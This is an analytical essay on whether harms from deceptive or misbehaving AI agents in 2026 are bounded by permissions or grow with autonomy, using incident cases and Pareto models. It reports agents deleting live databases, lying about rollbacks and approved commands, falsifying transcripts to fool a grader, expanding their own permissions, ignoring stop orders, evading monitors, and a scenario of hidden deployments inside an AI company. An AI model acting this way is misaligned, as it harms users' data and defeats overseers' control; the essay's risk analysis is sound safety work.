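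### How the definition changes the ranking

The following table compares the four cases with the most detailed accounts:

| Case | Most serious known effect | Target of any deception |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Administrator-level access, theft of private code and data | Mainly an automated grader and security checks |
| Opus 4.7 in Anthropic's test | Bulk download of user data, deleted records | None reported |
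| Mythos 5's package on PyPI | Malicious code on 15 systems, entry into a company's database | Whoever installed the package |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's test | Malicious code ran briefly in an isolated container | A maintainer and other developers |

The first two cases did the most damage, though which did more is debatable. The Hugging Face attack reached far more systems, but the company that Opus 4.7 attacked may have permanently lost its records. Without monetary figures for the losses, there is no obvious way to compare the two.

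Opus 4.7 drops out if the ranking covers only deception, because nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that it misled anyone. The Hugging Face attack stays at the top if deceiving a machine counts, since the agents falsified records to fool a grader. But under that definition almost any break-in could count as deception, because an intruder with a stolen password also gets a computer to treat them as someone else. Opus 4.7 might then return to the list.

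It is also doubtful that deception caused much of the damage at Hugging Face. The agents got in through exposed credentials and software flaws, not through the falsified transcripts, and would have done much the same damage if every transcript had been accurate. If only losses caused by someone's false belief count, the severity of the Hugging Face attack falls close to zero and the PyPI package becomes the most severe incident, because its code was run on those 15 systems on the assumption that it was an ordinary package. Even the package may not be a case of deception, since Mythos 5 may have thought the systems were part of the exercise.

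If deception requires concealing something from people, AISI's case ranks first, although it caused no identified harm. Only a few misleading labels in the Hugging Face attack would count, and most of Anthropic's cases would not. A stricter definition that requires an agent to hide its conduct from the people in charge of it would probably exclude AISI's case too, because the agent lied to outsiders but AISI's account does not describe any attempt to hide from AISI.

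An estimate of the tail therefore depends on how deception is defined. Under the broad definition, the record for 2026 includes a break-in across a major company's production systems. Under the narrower ones, the largest harms are closer to the lost files and wasted time that users described on X. Anyone estimating the tail should choose a definition before looking at the cases, because otherwise they could easily pick the one that gives the answer they expect.

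The low harm in AISI's case is weak evidence that deceiving people does little damage. The harm stayed low because one maintainer refused the code and one curious user ran it in a container, and other people might have been less careful.

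## The argument that permissions bound the harm

People who expect the harm from AI deception to stay small seldom count on someone like that maintainer. They count on the limits an operator sets before the agent starts work. At its strongest, their argument has four premises:

1. An agent can damage only what it can reach.
2. Operators decide what it can reach.
3. Most of what agents reach is code and data, which people can restore from copies.
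4. Monitoring stops an agent before it completes a long sequence of harmful actions.

If all four hold, the harm from any one incident has a low cap. Nobody has to know whether the agent is honest, because even an agent that lies about everything can't delete a database it can't open.

### Who holds it

The best-known version of this argument is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but want to prevent capability from turning into power, meaning the ability to change the world. They propose safeguards drawn mostly from ordinary engineering, including "least privilege", which gives each program only the access its task needs, and circuit breakers, which halt a system that crosses a preset threshold. They also want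 designers to make an agent's actions reversible where possible. They treat deception by AI as an engineering problem, and expect organisations not to let a system make consequential decisions until it has proved reliable in less important ones.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept most of the argument's premises but not its full conclusion. They concede that a misbehaving agent that controlled almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss, although they consider such a concentration of power a bigger problem than the accident.

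After the attack on Hugging Face, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) maintained in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that known control methods would have prevented the attack. Jason Keirstead, a security practitioner at LangGuard AI, agrees about the basics. He told The Stack that the test agents didn't need the package service through which they got out. But Kapoor and Narayanan admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and they no longer think existing methods will be enough for more capable agents without further investment. This is a large concession because the second premise is partly a prediction about how careful operators will be.

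Others accept the advice but doubt it will be enough. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) recommend asking whether a task needs each tool and what effects each action it allows could have, but they expect economic and strategic pressure to widen access anyway.

### The Replit case

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was using a coding agent from Replit to build an app for SaaStr, his community for people in the software business. Nine days in, the agent deleted the live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and about as many company profiles. By SaaStr's account, Lemkin had told the agent to freeze changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. The agent then told him that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database.

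That was false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. It is less clear whether the claim was deception. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. SaaStr says that the agent tried to conceal the deletion, but also that it had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. If the agent didn't know that a rollback would work, its claim doesn't count as deception under the working rule, which requires the system to have had the true information.

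Either way, the case supports the first premise, since the damage stayed inside one app's database, and the third, since the data was recovered. It supports the second premise less. Lemkin had not known that the version he was experimenting with shared a database with the live app, he had no way to enforce the freeze, and no monitor stopped the deletion.

SaaStr also says the agent's false claim nearly kept Lemkin from trying the backup. If he had believed the agent and started again, he would have lost the records even though a good copy existed. A lie can therefore make a recoverable loss permanent without the agent changing anything else.

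Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never be possible. Within days the company announced that it would automatically separate test and live databases. According to Replit's current documentation, its agent cannot modify the live database and can read only a copy of it. The same mistaken command would now destroy test data instead, which is how proponents of the permission argument say permissions should limit harm.

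The agent could still delete live data in some ways after the change. If it deletes a table from the test database, publishing the app applies that deletion to the live one, though Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. An app may also use an outside database, which Replit's rule presumably doesn't protect. And some older apps that users had copied from one another kept sharing a database until June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's loss.

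### What the operator grants and what the agent reaches

The first premise is nearly true by definition if "reach" includes everything an agent can affect through other people and programs. It is false if "reach" means only the files and accounts the agent can open, because an agent that publishes malicious code harms computers it never connects to. The second premise is true of the access an operator chooses to grant, but not of everything the agent can reach, and the harm depends on the latter.

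In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that provides software to car rental firms, in nine seconds. The agent, running in the coding tool Cursor, had found a token, a string of characters that works like a password. PocketOS's founder, Crane, had created the token to add and remove web domains. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* reports that he didn't know it could also be used to do anything his hosting company, Railway, allowed, including deleting live data.

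The agent seems to have meant to delete something else. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* quotes the agent's later explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test version. The agent's instructions forbade unrequested destructive commands. The agent said plainly what it had done, so this wasn't deception. The incident is still evidence about whether permissions cap the harm, because a deceptive agent would have found the same token.

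Crane had in effect granted access to some domain names, but the agent could reach the whole business. The Hugging Face and Anthropic break-ins are larger examples of access that nobody meant to give. In those cases, as in PocketOS, the operator had a definite but wrong belief about the limit.

### Losses that stay lost

Railway restored PocketOS's data, apparently in full, from a separate set of disaster backups, after first indicating that it could not. PocketOS's last available backup was three months old because the recent ones had been on the same storage volume as the database. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Railway also extended its policy of delaying deletions by 48 hours. Abdelwahab states the general lesson in the title of Railway's own account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

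Two weeks earlier, another Railway customer had made the same kind of deletion by hand and asked for any copy of the data (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). An employee replied that deletion through that interface was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour delay covered only deletions through the website. The public thread records no recovery, though Railway may have helped outside the thread or had no copy. But PocketOS's story had spread widely online and Railway's chief executive dealt with it himself, so PocketOS's data may have been recoverable partly because Railway tried hard.

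Even that rescue had narrow limits. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a business owner, docrocket-mad, asked for the same help after an accident destroyed the contents of the business's database. The accepted answer was that Railway could restore a deleted volume but could not reverse a command run inside a working database unless the customer had made backups. No one in the thread blames an AI, but an agent can delete a volume or run such a command.

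Home computers often have no provider behind them. Three users have described losses like these on company forums:

- In *AI Error*, a user of Cursor lost a 756-gigabyte drive with 25 years of photos and videos.
- In *Cursor Agent deleted all personal data on D* (2026), another lost more than 30 years of files. Recovery software brought back files that contained only zeros.
- In *GPT Sol5.6 deleted 1.5 TB of documents and part of OS*, the user reports losing tax documents, photos and code that had cost probably tens of thousands of dollars to build.

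Nobody has checked these reports, and an upset user may misjudge what an agent did. But they fit the pattern in better-documented cases. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* describes an agent that deleted about 15,000 of a venture capitalist's family photos. He got them back because another company, Apple, had a copy in iCloud, not because his agent was more careful than the others.

The third premise is therefore true of much of what agents handle now, which fits the mostly reversible harms in the transcripts that users posted on X. It is false of many home disks, and no backup can make stolen data private again or return money that an agent has sent to a stranger. Permanent losses like these refute the premise, but they refute the low cap only if agents also reach things that are both irreplaceable and very valuable. A lost photo collection, for example, is little evidence that losses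 can be enormous.

### Borrowed authority

An agent's permissions don't limit what a person can do or approve for it. The owner of the 756-gigabyte drive approved the fatal command because the agent said it was deleting node_modules, a folder of downloaded code that a programmer can easily replace. Afterwards it told him it had deleted no files. The agent waited for him to click "yes", as designed, but the approval step gave no protection because he was relying on the agent's description of what he was approving.

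The misdescription may have been an error. Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) also reports the false identities used in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. These were a clearer attempt to claim false authority. Stix and colleagues advise planning for future systems that manipulate poorly informed users into granting more tools and permissions.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interests. They also criticise existing tests of persuasion because subjects often lost nothing by agreeing, or lost only a small bonus that went to charity. If they're right, an agent will rarely persuade a bank clerk to knowingly give it access to the vault.

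The gap could remain even if that prediction is correct. Deceived people usually believe they are acting in their own interests. The Cursor user thought he was freeing up disk space, which he wanted to do. An agent also doesn't need superhuman skill to deceive someone, since human fraudsters with ordinary skill already get people to share passwords and approve false invoices. The outcome depends on whether the person can check the agent's claim without relying on the agent. A screen showing the exact folder and its size in gigabytes might have saved the Cursor user's photos.

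### Rogue traders

Banks have long dealt with people who have formal limits and reasons to hide what they do. In January 2008, the French bank Société Générale announced that it had lost €4.9 billion through the trades of one junior employee, Jérôme Kerviel. According to the bank's own investigation, published that May, the limit for his whole desk was €125 million. He had built up positions of about €50 billion, 400 times that limit and more than the bank's market value.

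Placing trades was Kerviel's job, so he didn't need to break into anything. The limit applied to the net position, so he entered fictitious trades that seemed to cancel the real ones. When control staff asked about oddities, he gave them invented explanations and sometimes forged emails. The investigators counted more than 70 alerts that had failed to expose him.

Like Lemkin's instruction to freeze the code, his limit was a rule, and staff enforced it by checking records that he could falsify. The fourth premise fails here, and more monitoring would not necessarily fix that, since the monitors noticed and he talked them out of their concerns. The size of the loss also depended little on how well he lied. At the end of 2007 his hidden trades were about €1.5 billion in profit. He continued the same sort of concealment into January, when markets fell and the positions lost about €6.4 billion.

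Every large bank then had reason to close the gap, but in 2011 the Swiss bank UBS lost $2.3 billion through unauthorised trading by Kweku Adoboli in its London office. He had also used fictitious trades to hide his positions. Britain's financial regulator fined UBS £29.7 million the following year for weak controls.

These cases are among the worst from decades of trading, and most traders stay within their limits, so the cases can't be used to estimate a tail exponent for AI agents. The comparison is also unfair to software, because a computer can block an order that exceeds a limit, whereas Société Générale's controls mostly checked positions after the trades. Few agents can trade with billions in borrowed money, either. But the cases do show that a formal limit doesn't necessarily limit the loss. The loss stays below the formal limit only if the limit is enforced by something that the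 person or agent can't mislead.

### Whether the gaps can be closed

Defenders of the argument can reply that every failure described here had a known fix. Replit separated its databases, and Railway delayed deletions. Prisma, which makes database software, now refuses the most destructive commands from any agent it detects until a human consents. Prisma says a better warning isn't enough and wants systems in which the catastrophic action "can't be initiated at all".

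The reply holds when the control actually prevents the action. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that it had searched recent internal tests of unreleased models for escapes. In the tests run inside its own sandbox tooling, it found no case of a model breaking through the boundary to reach forbidden outside resources. Anthropic acknowledged that its earlier break-ins had shown that it relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It has since added software that blocks an attempted escape before the command runs, which would matter in a case like PocketOS, where no one could have reacted within the nine seconds.

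This evidence is encouraging but limited. Searchers can find only the escapes they recognise, and a sandbox that contains today's models may not contain later ones. Comparing losses among similar companies with and without such controls would help, but so far there are only individual cases and companies' descriptions of their own products.

The order of events also weakens the reply. Replit and Railway closed their gaps after someone lost data, and Railway's staff could explain the dangerous interface to a customer two weeks before an agent used it on PocketOS. If companies fix gaps only after a loss, the fixes make repeats less likely but don't limit the first loss of each kind. That can be tolerable when first losses are small. Kapoor and Narayanan think they generally will be, and point out that when the public learned about the 2026 incidents, the agents involved were still far from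 causing serious harm and were bad at hiding their traces.

People also remove controls that get in their way. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, a Replit user acknowledges good reasons for separate databases but finds them annoying and asks how to return to the old setup. Another user suggests pointing the live app at the test database, and a third confirms that this works. Doing so would recreate the setup that led to the loss of Lemkin's records.

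### Many caps make one tail

Even if permissions cap the harm an incident can cause in each deployment, harm across deployments can still be heavy-tailed, because the caps differ. An agent that sorts one person's photos and an agent that runs a payment system may both be perfectly confined, but the payment agent can do far more damage within its limits.

Let C be the cap of the deployment where an incident happens, and suppose the caps follow a Pareto distribution with minimum c and tail exponent α. The incident destroys a fraction U of everything within reach, where U is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on C. Its severity is S = U × C.

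For the loss to exceed some amount s, at least as large as c, the cap must first exceed s. The chance of that is (c/s)^α. The fraction destroyed must then exceed s/C, which has a chance of 1 − s/C because U is uniform. Among deployments with caps above s, the ratio C/s is itself Pareto, with a minimum of 1 and the same exponent, so the average of s/C is

∫₁^∞ (1/x) × αx^(−α−1) dx = α/(1 + α)

The average chance that the fraction is large enough is therefore 1 − α/(1 + α), or 1/(1 + α). Multiplying the two chances gives

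P(S > s) = (c/s)^α / (1 + α)

This is the survival function of the caps divided by a constant, so losses have the same tail exponent as caps. With a smallest cap of $1,000, the chances are:

| Tail exponent of the caps | Loss above $10,000 | Loss above $100,000 | Loss above $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 2 | 0.33% | 0.0033% | 0.000033% |
| α = 1 | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| α = 0.5 | 21% | 6.7% | 2.1% |

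No agent in this model exceeds its permissions. When α is 1, nine in ten deployments have a cap below $10,000, so their operators would be right to say that nothing very bad can happen to them. But this does not make the total harm from all agents predictable.

If the fraction U is not uniform but is still independent of the cap, the exponent stays the same and the factor 1/(1 + α) becomes the average of U^α. With α = 1, monitoring that always stopped an agent after exactly 1% of the possible damage would make losses above any given large size 50 times rarer than in the table. That reduction would be valuable, but a loss of $10 million would still be a tenth as likely as a loss of $1 million, as before.

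Independence matters much more. If operators protect valuable assets better, the fraction lost should fall as the cap rises. If a cap 100 times higher brings losses only ten times larger, the exponent doubles. Caps with α = 1 then produce losses with α = 2, and the largest cap hardly affects the average loss. Careful operators could also have fewer incidents. If every tenfold rise in the cap made incidents ten times rarer per deployment, the exponent would rise by one.

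The best surviving version of the permission argument seems to be one that assumes protection improves fast enough, as the value at stake rises, to bound the harm. Protection against deletion probably does improve, since a large company is more likely to keep separate copies than someone with one disk at home. There is less reason for confidence about data theft, because agents got into both OpenAI and Hugging Face, which are technically sophisticated companies with a great deal to protect.

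Shared software can also link caps that would otherwise be separate. Thousands of customers may depend on one hosting company or coding tool. If a single flaw lets an agent reach many of them, the limit on total harm is closer to the sum of their caps than to any one cap. Narayanan and Kapoor's example of an agent on almost every consumer device is the extreme case.

There appears to be no public survey of the monetary value of what deployed agents can reach, so company size has to serve as a rough guide to how unequal the caps are. *Zipf Distribution of U.S. Firm Sizes* (Axtell, 2001) found that the number of employees in American firms follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of about 1.06. If caps grew in proportion to firm size, and protection didn't improve with it, losses would have nearly the same exponent. That is close to 1, the value at which every tenfold rise in the largest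 cap adds the same amount to the average loss.

But caps may not grow in proportion to company size. A bank might give its agents access only to a help page, while a three-person start-up gives one agent access to everything it owns. SaaStr's and PocketOS's agents both reached a live database. If small companies are generally this permissive and large ones this strict, caps vary less than company sizes do, and α is higher than 1.06.

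A survey could narrow this down by asking operators to list every password and token their agents can find, and the value of what each one gives access to. It would also have to test the tokens, because operators may not know everything a token can do. In March 2026, for example, Crane would have said that his was for changing some domain names.

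## The argument that the tail grows with autonomy and access

A survey of what agents can reach would soon be out of date if operators kept giving them more. People who expect the worst incidents to get worse think operators are doing exactly that, and that recorded harms are small mainly because agents have had little of value to damage. Their argument has four premises:

1. The harm from misbehaviour depends on how often AI systems misbehave and on what people entrust to them.
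2. People are entrusting them with more valuable systems and longer tasks, and are running more of them.
3. Agents that conceal what they did delay discovery, which gives the harm longer to grow.
4. Misbehaviour will not become rare fast enough to make up for this.

If all four premises hold, the largest harms will grow even if AI systems behave no worse than they do now. Proponents often leave the last premise unstated, although most objections to the argument are to that premise.

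### Who makes the argument

Shaffer Shane and colleagues make this argument most directly. They expect agents with today's tendencies to do much more damage once operators connect them to critical infrastructure, large sums of money or physical machinery. The claim is conditional on those tendencies staying the same, and their data can't show whether the tendencies are rising or falling.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) makes the stronger claim that risk can rise even while behaviour improves. Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but also probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. The report compares the model to an experienced mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but may put clients in more danger because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs.

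The same thing happened at Anthropic, where Mythos Preview seemed so reliable that staff came to use it widely, often with more access and less human involvement than earlier models had. It rarely failed, but when it did, it sometimes took reckless measures to finish a task, and early versions occasionally seemed to hide them.

The comparison is a reply to the objection that newer models misbehave less. They may, but if operators respond by granting more access, the added access offsets part of the improvement. The amount of access needed to cancel a given improvement depends on the tail. Suppose that losses follow a Pareto distribution with exponent α, and that multiplying what agents can damage by k makes every loss k times larger. The number of incidents with losses above any given large amount then rises by a factor of k^α. In Anthropic's simulated hacking exercise, the drop from 80%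 to 30% made severely harmful actions 2.7 times rarer. If α is 0.5, a sevenfold increase in what agents can damage would cancel that improvement. If α is 2, an increase of about 60% would be enough.

Anthropic assessed whether the model's actions could make a later catastrophe more likely, for instance by corrupting safety research, rather than forecasting losses per incident. It rated that risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that by August the company had changed the rating to "low" because it had become less certain. Both ratings are judgements and are not based on a count of incidents.

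Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the attack on Hugging Face for METR, made a more drastic prediction in August 2026. Speaking for herself, she said that within six months agents would probably be able to keep a hidden deployment running inside an AI company. Such a deployment could recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company handed more of its work to agents, they could come to control the development of their own successors. If she is right, the upper limit on harm is very high, because governments and armies may by then depend on the same systems.

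Cotra bases this on how fast agents' behaviour has changed. Six months before the attack, the typical public case was a single agent that edited the tests it had to pass. In July, more than a thousand agents cooperated for days. She judges the attack to be more than halfway from those earlier cases to a full takeover by AI. But this compares the severity of behaviour, and nobody knows how that translates into damage. She acknowledges that the agents made little effort to hide from people, though she thinks they easily could have.

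Her six months end in February 2027, so the prediction is still open. In April, Anthropic had given reasons to expect it would catch a hidden deployment. The agents would have to evade safeguards added later as well as those already in place, and AI chips are so valuable that staff would probably notice unauthorized use. However, Anthropic classed these as weak protections.

### Autonomy and access in 2026

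There is good evidence that agents are getting longer tasks and more access, but little on how fast.

In April, Anthropic said Mythos Preview could do a wide range of tasks that would take a specialist hours or days, though not fully reliably. An agent may finish a day's work in an hour, so this doesn't mean the model works unattended for days. The security tests in which Anthropic's models broke into real systems are more direct evidence of long unattended work, because each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work.

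Anthropic acknowledged that Mythos Preview had the opportunity to take most of the actions that worried the company, and that it could not rely on limited permissions to rule out any of its danger scenarios. It did deny the model permission to manage access controls. Among the problems in the company's August report, Thezvi lists an instance of unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. An AI developer may give its agents more freedom than a bank or a hospital would, so its practice is a poor guide to that of the average operator.

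Agents sometimes extend their own access. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe a Gemini agent that edited a configuration file to change its permission from reading a code repository to writing to it. Another agent, after its operator revoked its access to the chat service Discord, took over a second agent's account and kept posting. Agents also create other agents. One called JARVIS set up a new agent, VISION, without asking its user, to share its workload. Gemini, while in a mode that allowed it only to make plans, reportedly started a separate agent that could carry them out. Each of these reports is a single post on X, so they can't establish how common such behaviour is, but they do show that access can grow without any decision by an operator.

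Comparable figures from different dates would help, such as the share of agents that could move money or delete live data in January and again in December, but no such series appears to be public. The strongest support for the second premise is therefore one company's description of its own practice.

Operators also take access away. Anthropic switched off the internet for its internal evaluations after the false police tip, and Replit stopped its agent from changing live databases. Tightening permissions after every serious incident might keep access from growing faster than safety allowed, but an operator can respond only to incidents it knows about. Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in about 141,000 test runs, and thezvi points out that the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. The restrictions may also be temporary, as Anthropic meant its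 own to last only until it trusted its monitoring.

### How delay can make the tail heavy

Concealment has a large effect on the tail if harm compounds until someone discovers it. Suppose that an incident starts with harm s₀, which then grows exponentially at rate g, and that discovery stops it after a time T. The severity is

S = s₀ × e^(gT)

Suppose also that discovery comes at a constant rate λ, so that each hour brings the same chance of discovery however long the incident has lasted. The chance that it lasts longer than t is then e^(−λt). For the harm to exceed s, the incident must last longer than log(s/s₀)/g, where log is the natural logarithm. Substituting this for t gives

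P(S > s) = (s₀/s)^(λ/g)

This is a Pareto distribution with tail exponent α = λ/g. The probability of a delay falls exponentially with its length while the harm it allows grows exponentially, so harm follows a power law. To be extremely harmful, an incident need only last much longer than the others.

If harm doubles every day, g is about 0.69 per day, and the average time to discovery has the following effects:

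| Average time to discovery | Tail exponent α | Chance that harm grows more than a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 4.3 | about 1 in 450 million |
| 1 day | 1.4 | 0.13% |
| 2 days | 0.72 | 3.6% |
| 1 week | 0.21 | 39% |

If discovery takes more than about 35 hours on average, the exponent falls below 1 and the mean becomes infinite unless there is a cap. Slightly better concealment could therefore change the kind of tail even if the agent's other behavior stayed the same.

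The result depends on compounding. If the harm instead grows by a fixed amount each day, severity has an exponential tail, and doubling the time to discovery only doubles the added harm. With an initial loss of $1,000 that grows by $1,000 a day, and discovery after two days on average, the mean loss is $3,000. The loss would take 99 days to reach 100 times its initial size, and an incident would practically never go undiscovered that long.

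Some cases fall in between. If an agent adds one helper a day and each helper does the same damage per day, total damage grows roughly with the square of time. The tail is then heavier than any exponential but thinner than any Pareto, and the average loss is finite however slow discovery is.

An incident can also end because the agent finishes its task or runs out of budget. If runs end for such reasons at a constant rate μ, and the harm stops with them, the exponent α becomes (λ + μ)/g. Longer tasks lower μ and therefore α. If harm doubles daily and discovery takes two days on average, α is 2.2 when runs last one day on average and 0.93 when they last a week. Harm can continue after a run ends if the agent leaves behind something that keeps doing damage, such as malicious code or a false result that other people rely on.

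Access and delay also reinforce each other. Let an incident start at $1,000 and double daily until someone discovers it or it has consumed everything within reach:

| Average time to discovery | Mean loss with $1 million in reach | Mean loss with $1 billion in reach |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $1,300 | $1,300 |
| 2 days | $22,000 | $166,000 |

A thousand times more access barely changes the average loss when discovery is quick, but makes it more than seven times larger when discovery is slow. An operator who extends an agent's access while keeping discovery fast may therefore add little risk, which supports the view that harm will stay small.

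### Whether monitoring keeps up

The most natural objection to the third premise is that monitoring improves too. In this model, if a check reliably found every problem within a day, harm could at most double, so it would stay low however much the agent could reach.

But the average time to discovery can be misleading, because a few well-hidden incidents can determine the tail even when monitors find most incidents quickly. Suppose that monitors take 8 hours on average to find 95% of incidents and two days on average to find the other 5%, which are better hidden. The overall average is 10 hours. An analyst who put only that average into the model would estimate the chance of a hundredfold increase at about 1 in 8 million. The true chance is about 1 in 550, and nearly all of it comes from the hidden 5%.

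Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview give some idea of how often concealment works. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Earlier models almost never succeeded when reasoning at length in writing, while Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time. Anthropic considers this low, and the model was also bad at keeping a secret password through a long conversation. But these tests measure whether a monitor catches a single attempt, and a model that evades the monitor once may still be caught later.

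Anthropic also tested the monitoring program that watches its models during training. The monitor flagged about 90% of a varied set of known cheating methods often enough to count as a severe problem. The researchers then had Mythos Preview rewrite transcripts of the reliably detected methods to make the cheating harder to spot. It brought none of them below that threshold with one attempt at each, but about 40% with up to 50 attempts and access to the monitor's reasoning. Anthropic regards the second test as unrealistically hard on the monitor, because it does not train its models against it. The results suggest that monitoring works well against models that can't practise evading it.

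Anthropic concluded that maintaining safeguards as models become more capable would not be enough, and that it had to improve them faster. It thought this was achievable but far from guaranteed.

### Whether harm compounds

Most recorded incidents don't fit the compounding model. A deletion, such as the one at PocketOS, does its damage at once, and the loss does not compound afterward.

Other incidents last longer, but their harm doesn't accelerate. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that an agent built on the model Kimi failed to start Claude Opus as its user had asked, and then pretended to be Opus for seven hours. Grok misled a user for months with invented review queues. In both cases, each additional hour or week probably wasted about as much of the user's time as the one before. The harm from Mythos 5's malicious package also seems closer to steady growth, since systems downloaded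 it one after another and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that they passed it on.

The clearest sign of compounding is the message board in the Hugging Face attack, which grew from about 50 agents in its first few hours to about 1,200 within a week. Agents shared methods there, so each new participant could make the others more effective. But the agents could recruit only others that OpenAI had already launched. The number of participants also does not measure damage, and no account describes how the damage grew day by day.

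Software offers more dangerous routes. An agent could hide a flaw in code that other programs copy, or corrupt the data used to train its successors. Anthropic discusses both, and notes that a consistently misaligned model could take small steps that make larger ones possible later. That would be real compounding, because each step would increase the harm the next could do. No public incident has clearly compounded in this way.

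Discovery may also fail to stop the harm. In one of the cases on X, a coding agent obtained a user's credentials and published malicious packages to npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The agent continued after the user told it to stop, and the user couldn't remove the packages because of login problems the agent had created. For such cases, λ has to be the rate at which someone contains the harm, which is lower than the rate of discovery.

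Data breaches provide a rough statistical test because researchers have records of both size and delay. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette (2019) examined nearly 700 breaches at American businesses from 2011 and 2012 and found no relationship between a breach's size and the time it took to enter a public database. If the amount of stolen data compounded until discovery, breaches with long delays should have been larger. One likely reason they weren't is that an intruder who reaches a database can copy all of it at once. The test is imperfect because the delay also includes the time victims took to report the breach and volunteers took to record it.

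For breaches entered in the second half of 2012, the average delay in discovery was 190 days, but the median was only 49, and one in ten took more than 570. If the rate of discovery were constant, as the model assumes, the same average would give a median of 132 days, and one in ten would take more than 437. So most breaches surfaced quickly, but a minority stayed hidden for much longer than the model predicts. If AI incidents follow the same pattern and their harm compounds, the tail would be even heavier than the calculated exponents indicate.

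On present evidence, the concealment premise describes a possible route to a heavy tail more than an observed one. The access premise doesn't depend on harm compounding over time, because a single deletion or theft can be very large if the agent has enough access.

### Data breaches as a test of a rising cap

We can also use data breaches to test whether the worst cases grow as organisations hold more data. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2015) had estimated the maximum at 200 million records. The breach of 3 billion records was far larger, which seems to show that the maximum had risen.

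The date of the breach rules this out as the main explanation. Hackett (2017), in *Yahoo Raises Breach Estimate to Full 3 Billion Accounts*, dates it to August 2013, about twenty months before the end of the data behind the first estimate. The researchers could not have known about it when they made their estimate, because Yahoo did not disclose it until December 2016. Yahoo then put the number of accounts affected at more than 1 billion, and ten months later raised it to 3 billion, which was every account it had.

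Their method was sound for the data they had. They fitted a generalised Pareto curve to the logarithms of the 50 largest breaches and found that the sizes bunched up below a limit, as they would near a real cap. But the largest breach was missing from their data, so the apparent limit partly reflected what companies had disclosed. An estimate of the cap on AI deception from today's record could be wrong for the same reason.

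The Yahoo breach is still evidence that the amount of data a company holds sets the maximum size of a breach, since the intruders took data on every account. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette also compared breaches at companies with different market values. A company worth ten times as much was about four times as likely to suffer a breach, and its large breaches (those at the 90th percentile) were about 4.6 times as big. The increase in breach size levelled off for companies worth more than $10 billion.

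This supports the first premise of the growth argument. Organisations with more to lose lost more, and any extra protection they bought did not cancel the difference, though losses grew more slowly than company value. But the frequency result may not apply to AI agents, because criminals look for valuable targets, whereas most of the agents in recorded incidents damaged things they came across while doing their tasks.

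Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, in *Hype and heavy tails*, found no trend in the size or frequency of 2,253 data breaches that became public in the United States between 2005 and September 2015. The median size was 383 records for breaches caused by negligence and 3,141 for malicious ones. To check whether the many small breaches were hiding a trend among the large ones, they looked separately at breaches of at least 500,000 records and found no trend there either.

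Breach sizes have a heavy tail, so yearly totals swing widely even when nothing has changed, which explains why so many people saw an upward trend. In simulations with no trend, the number of stolen records rose by about 282% from one year to the next in 17.6% of cases. Industry reports had treated a rise of that size as alarming. One bad month of AI incidents, such as July 2026, is likewise weak evidence that the distribution has changed.

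But a model that fits typical breaches can be badly wrong about the largest. Edwards and colleagues gave a 25.7% chance of a breach of at least 80 million records within three years, and Yahoo disclosed one in that period. That is consistent with their forecast, but Yahoo's breach involved 3 billion records, and their published parameters for malicious breaches imply only about a 0.3% chance of one that large in those three years. They had noted that the largest breaches in their own data departed from the fitted curve.

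The two groups' results are easier to reconcile if we separate hacking from other causes. With data up to September 2017, Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette found that the overall number of large breaches was still steady, and that hacks had become more severe while lost devices and accidental disclosures had not. Hacks of more than 10,000 records became about 8% more frequent each year, and hacks of more than a million records about 19%. The tail exponent for hacks fell from between 0.6 and 0.7 before 2007 to between 0.3 and 0.4 after 2015. Edwards and colleagues had grouped hacks with insider theft and card fraud, and their data ended two years earlier.

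AI incident databases could hide a trend in the same way, because incidents with deceptive agents could become much worse while the typical entry stayed the same.

A record count also overstates how heavy the tail is in money. Yahoo's stolen data, for example, did not include bank details, payment cards or passwords in readable form, according to DW's *All 3 billion Yahoo users affected by 2013 hack* (2017). Large breaches generally cost less per record than small ones. If cost grows as size to the power b, a tail exponent of α for size becomes α/b for cost. Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette used an α of 0.35 for hacks and cite two estimates of b. The higher, 0.76, comes from moderate breaches and gives a cost exponent of about 0.46. The lower, 0.3, comes from data that include larger breaches and gives about 1.2. The mean cost would be finite without any cap in the second case but not in the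 first. (This ignores the variation in cost among breaches of the same size.)

They also cite a study that found breaches had not become more costly, presumably because companies had become better at limiting the damage. This is the best evidence from data breaches against the growth argument, since access and attacks both grew while losses apparently did not. But people can limit the damage only if they know about the breach, and Yahoo's users had no reason to change their passwords for more than three years.

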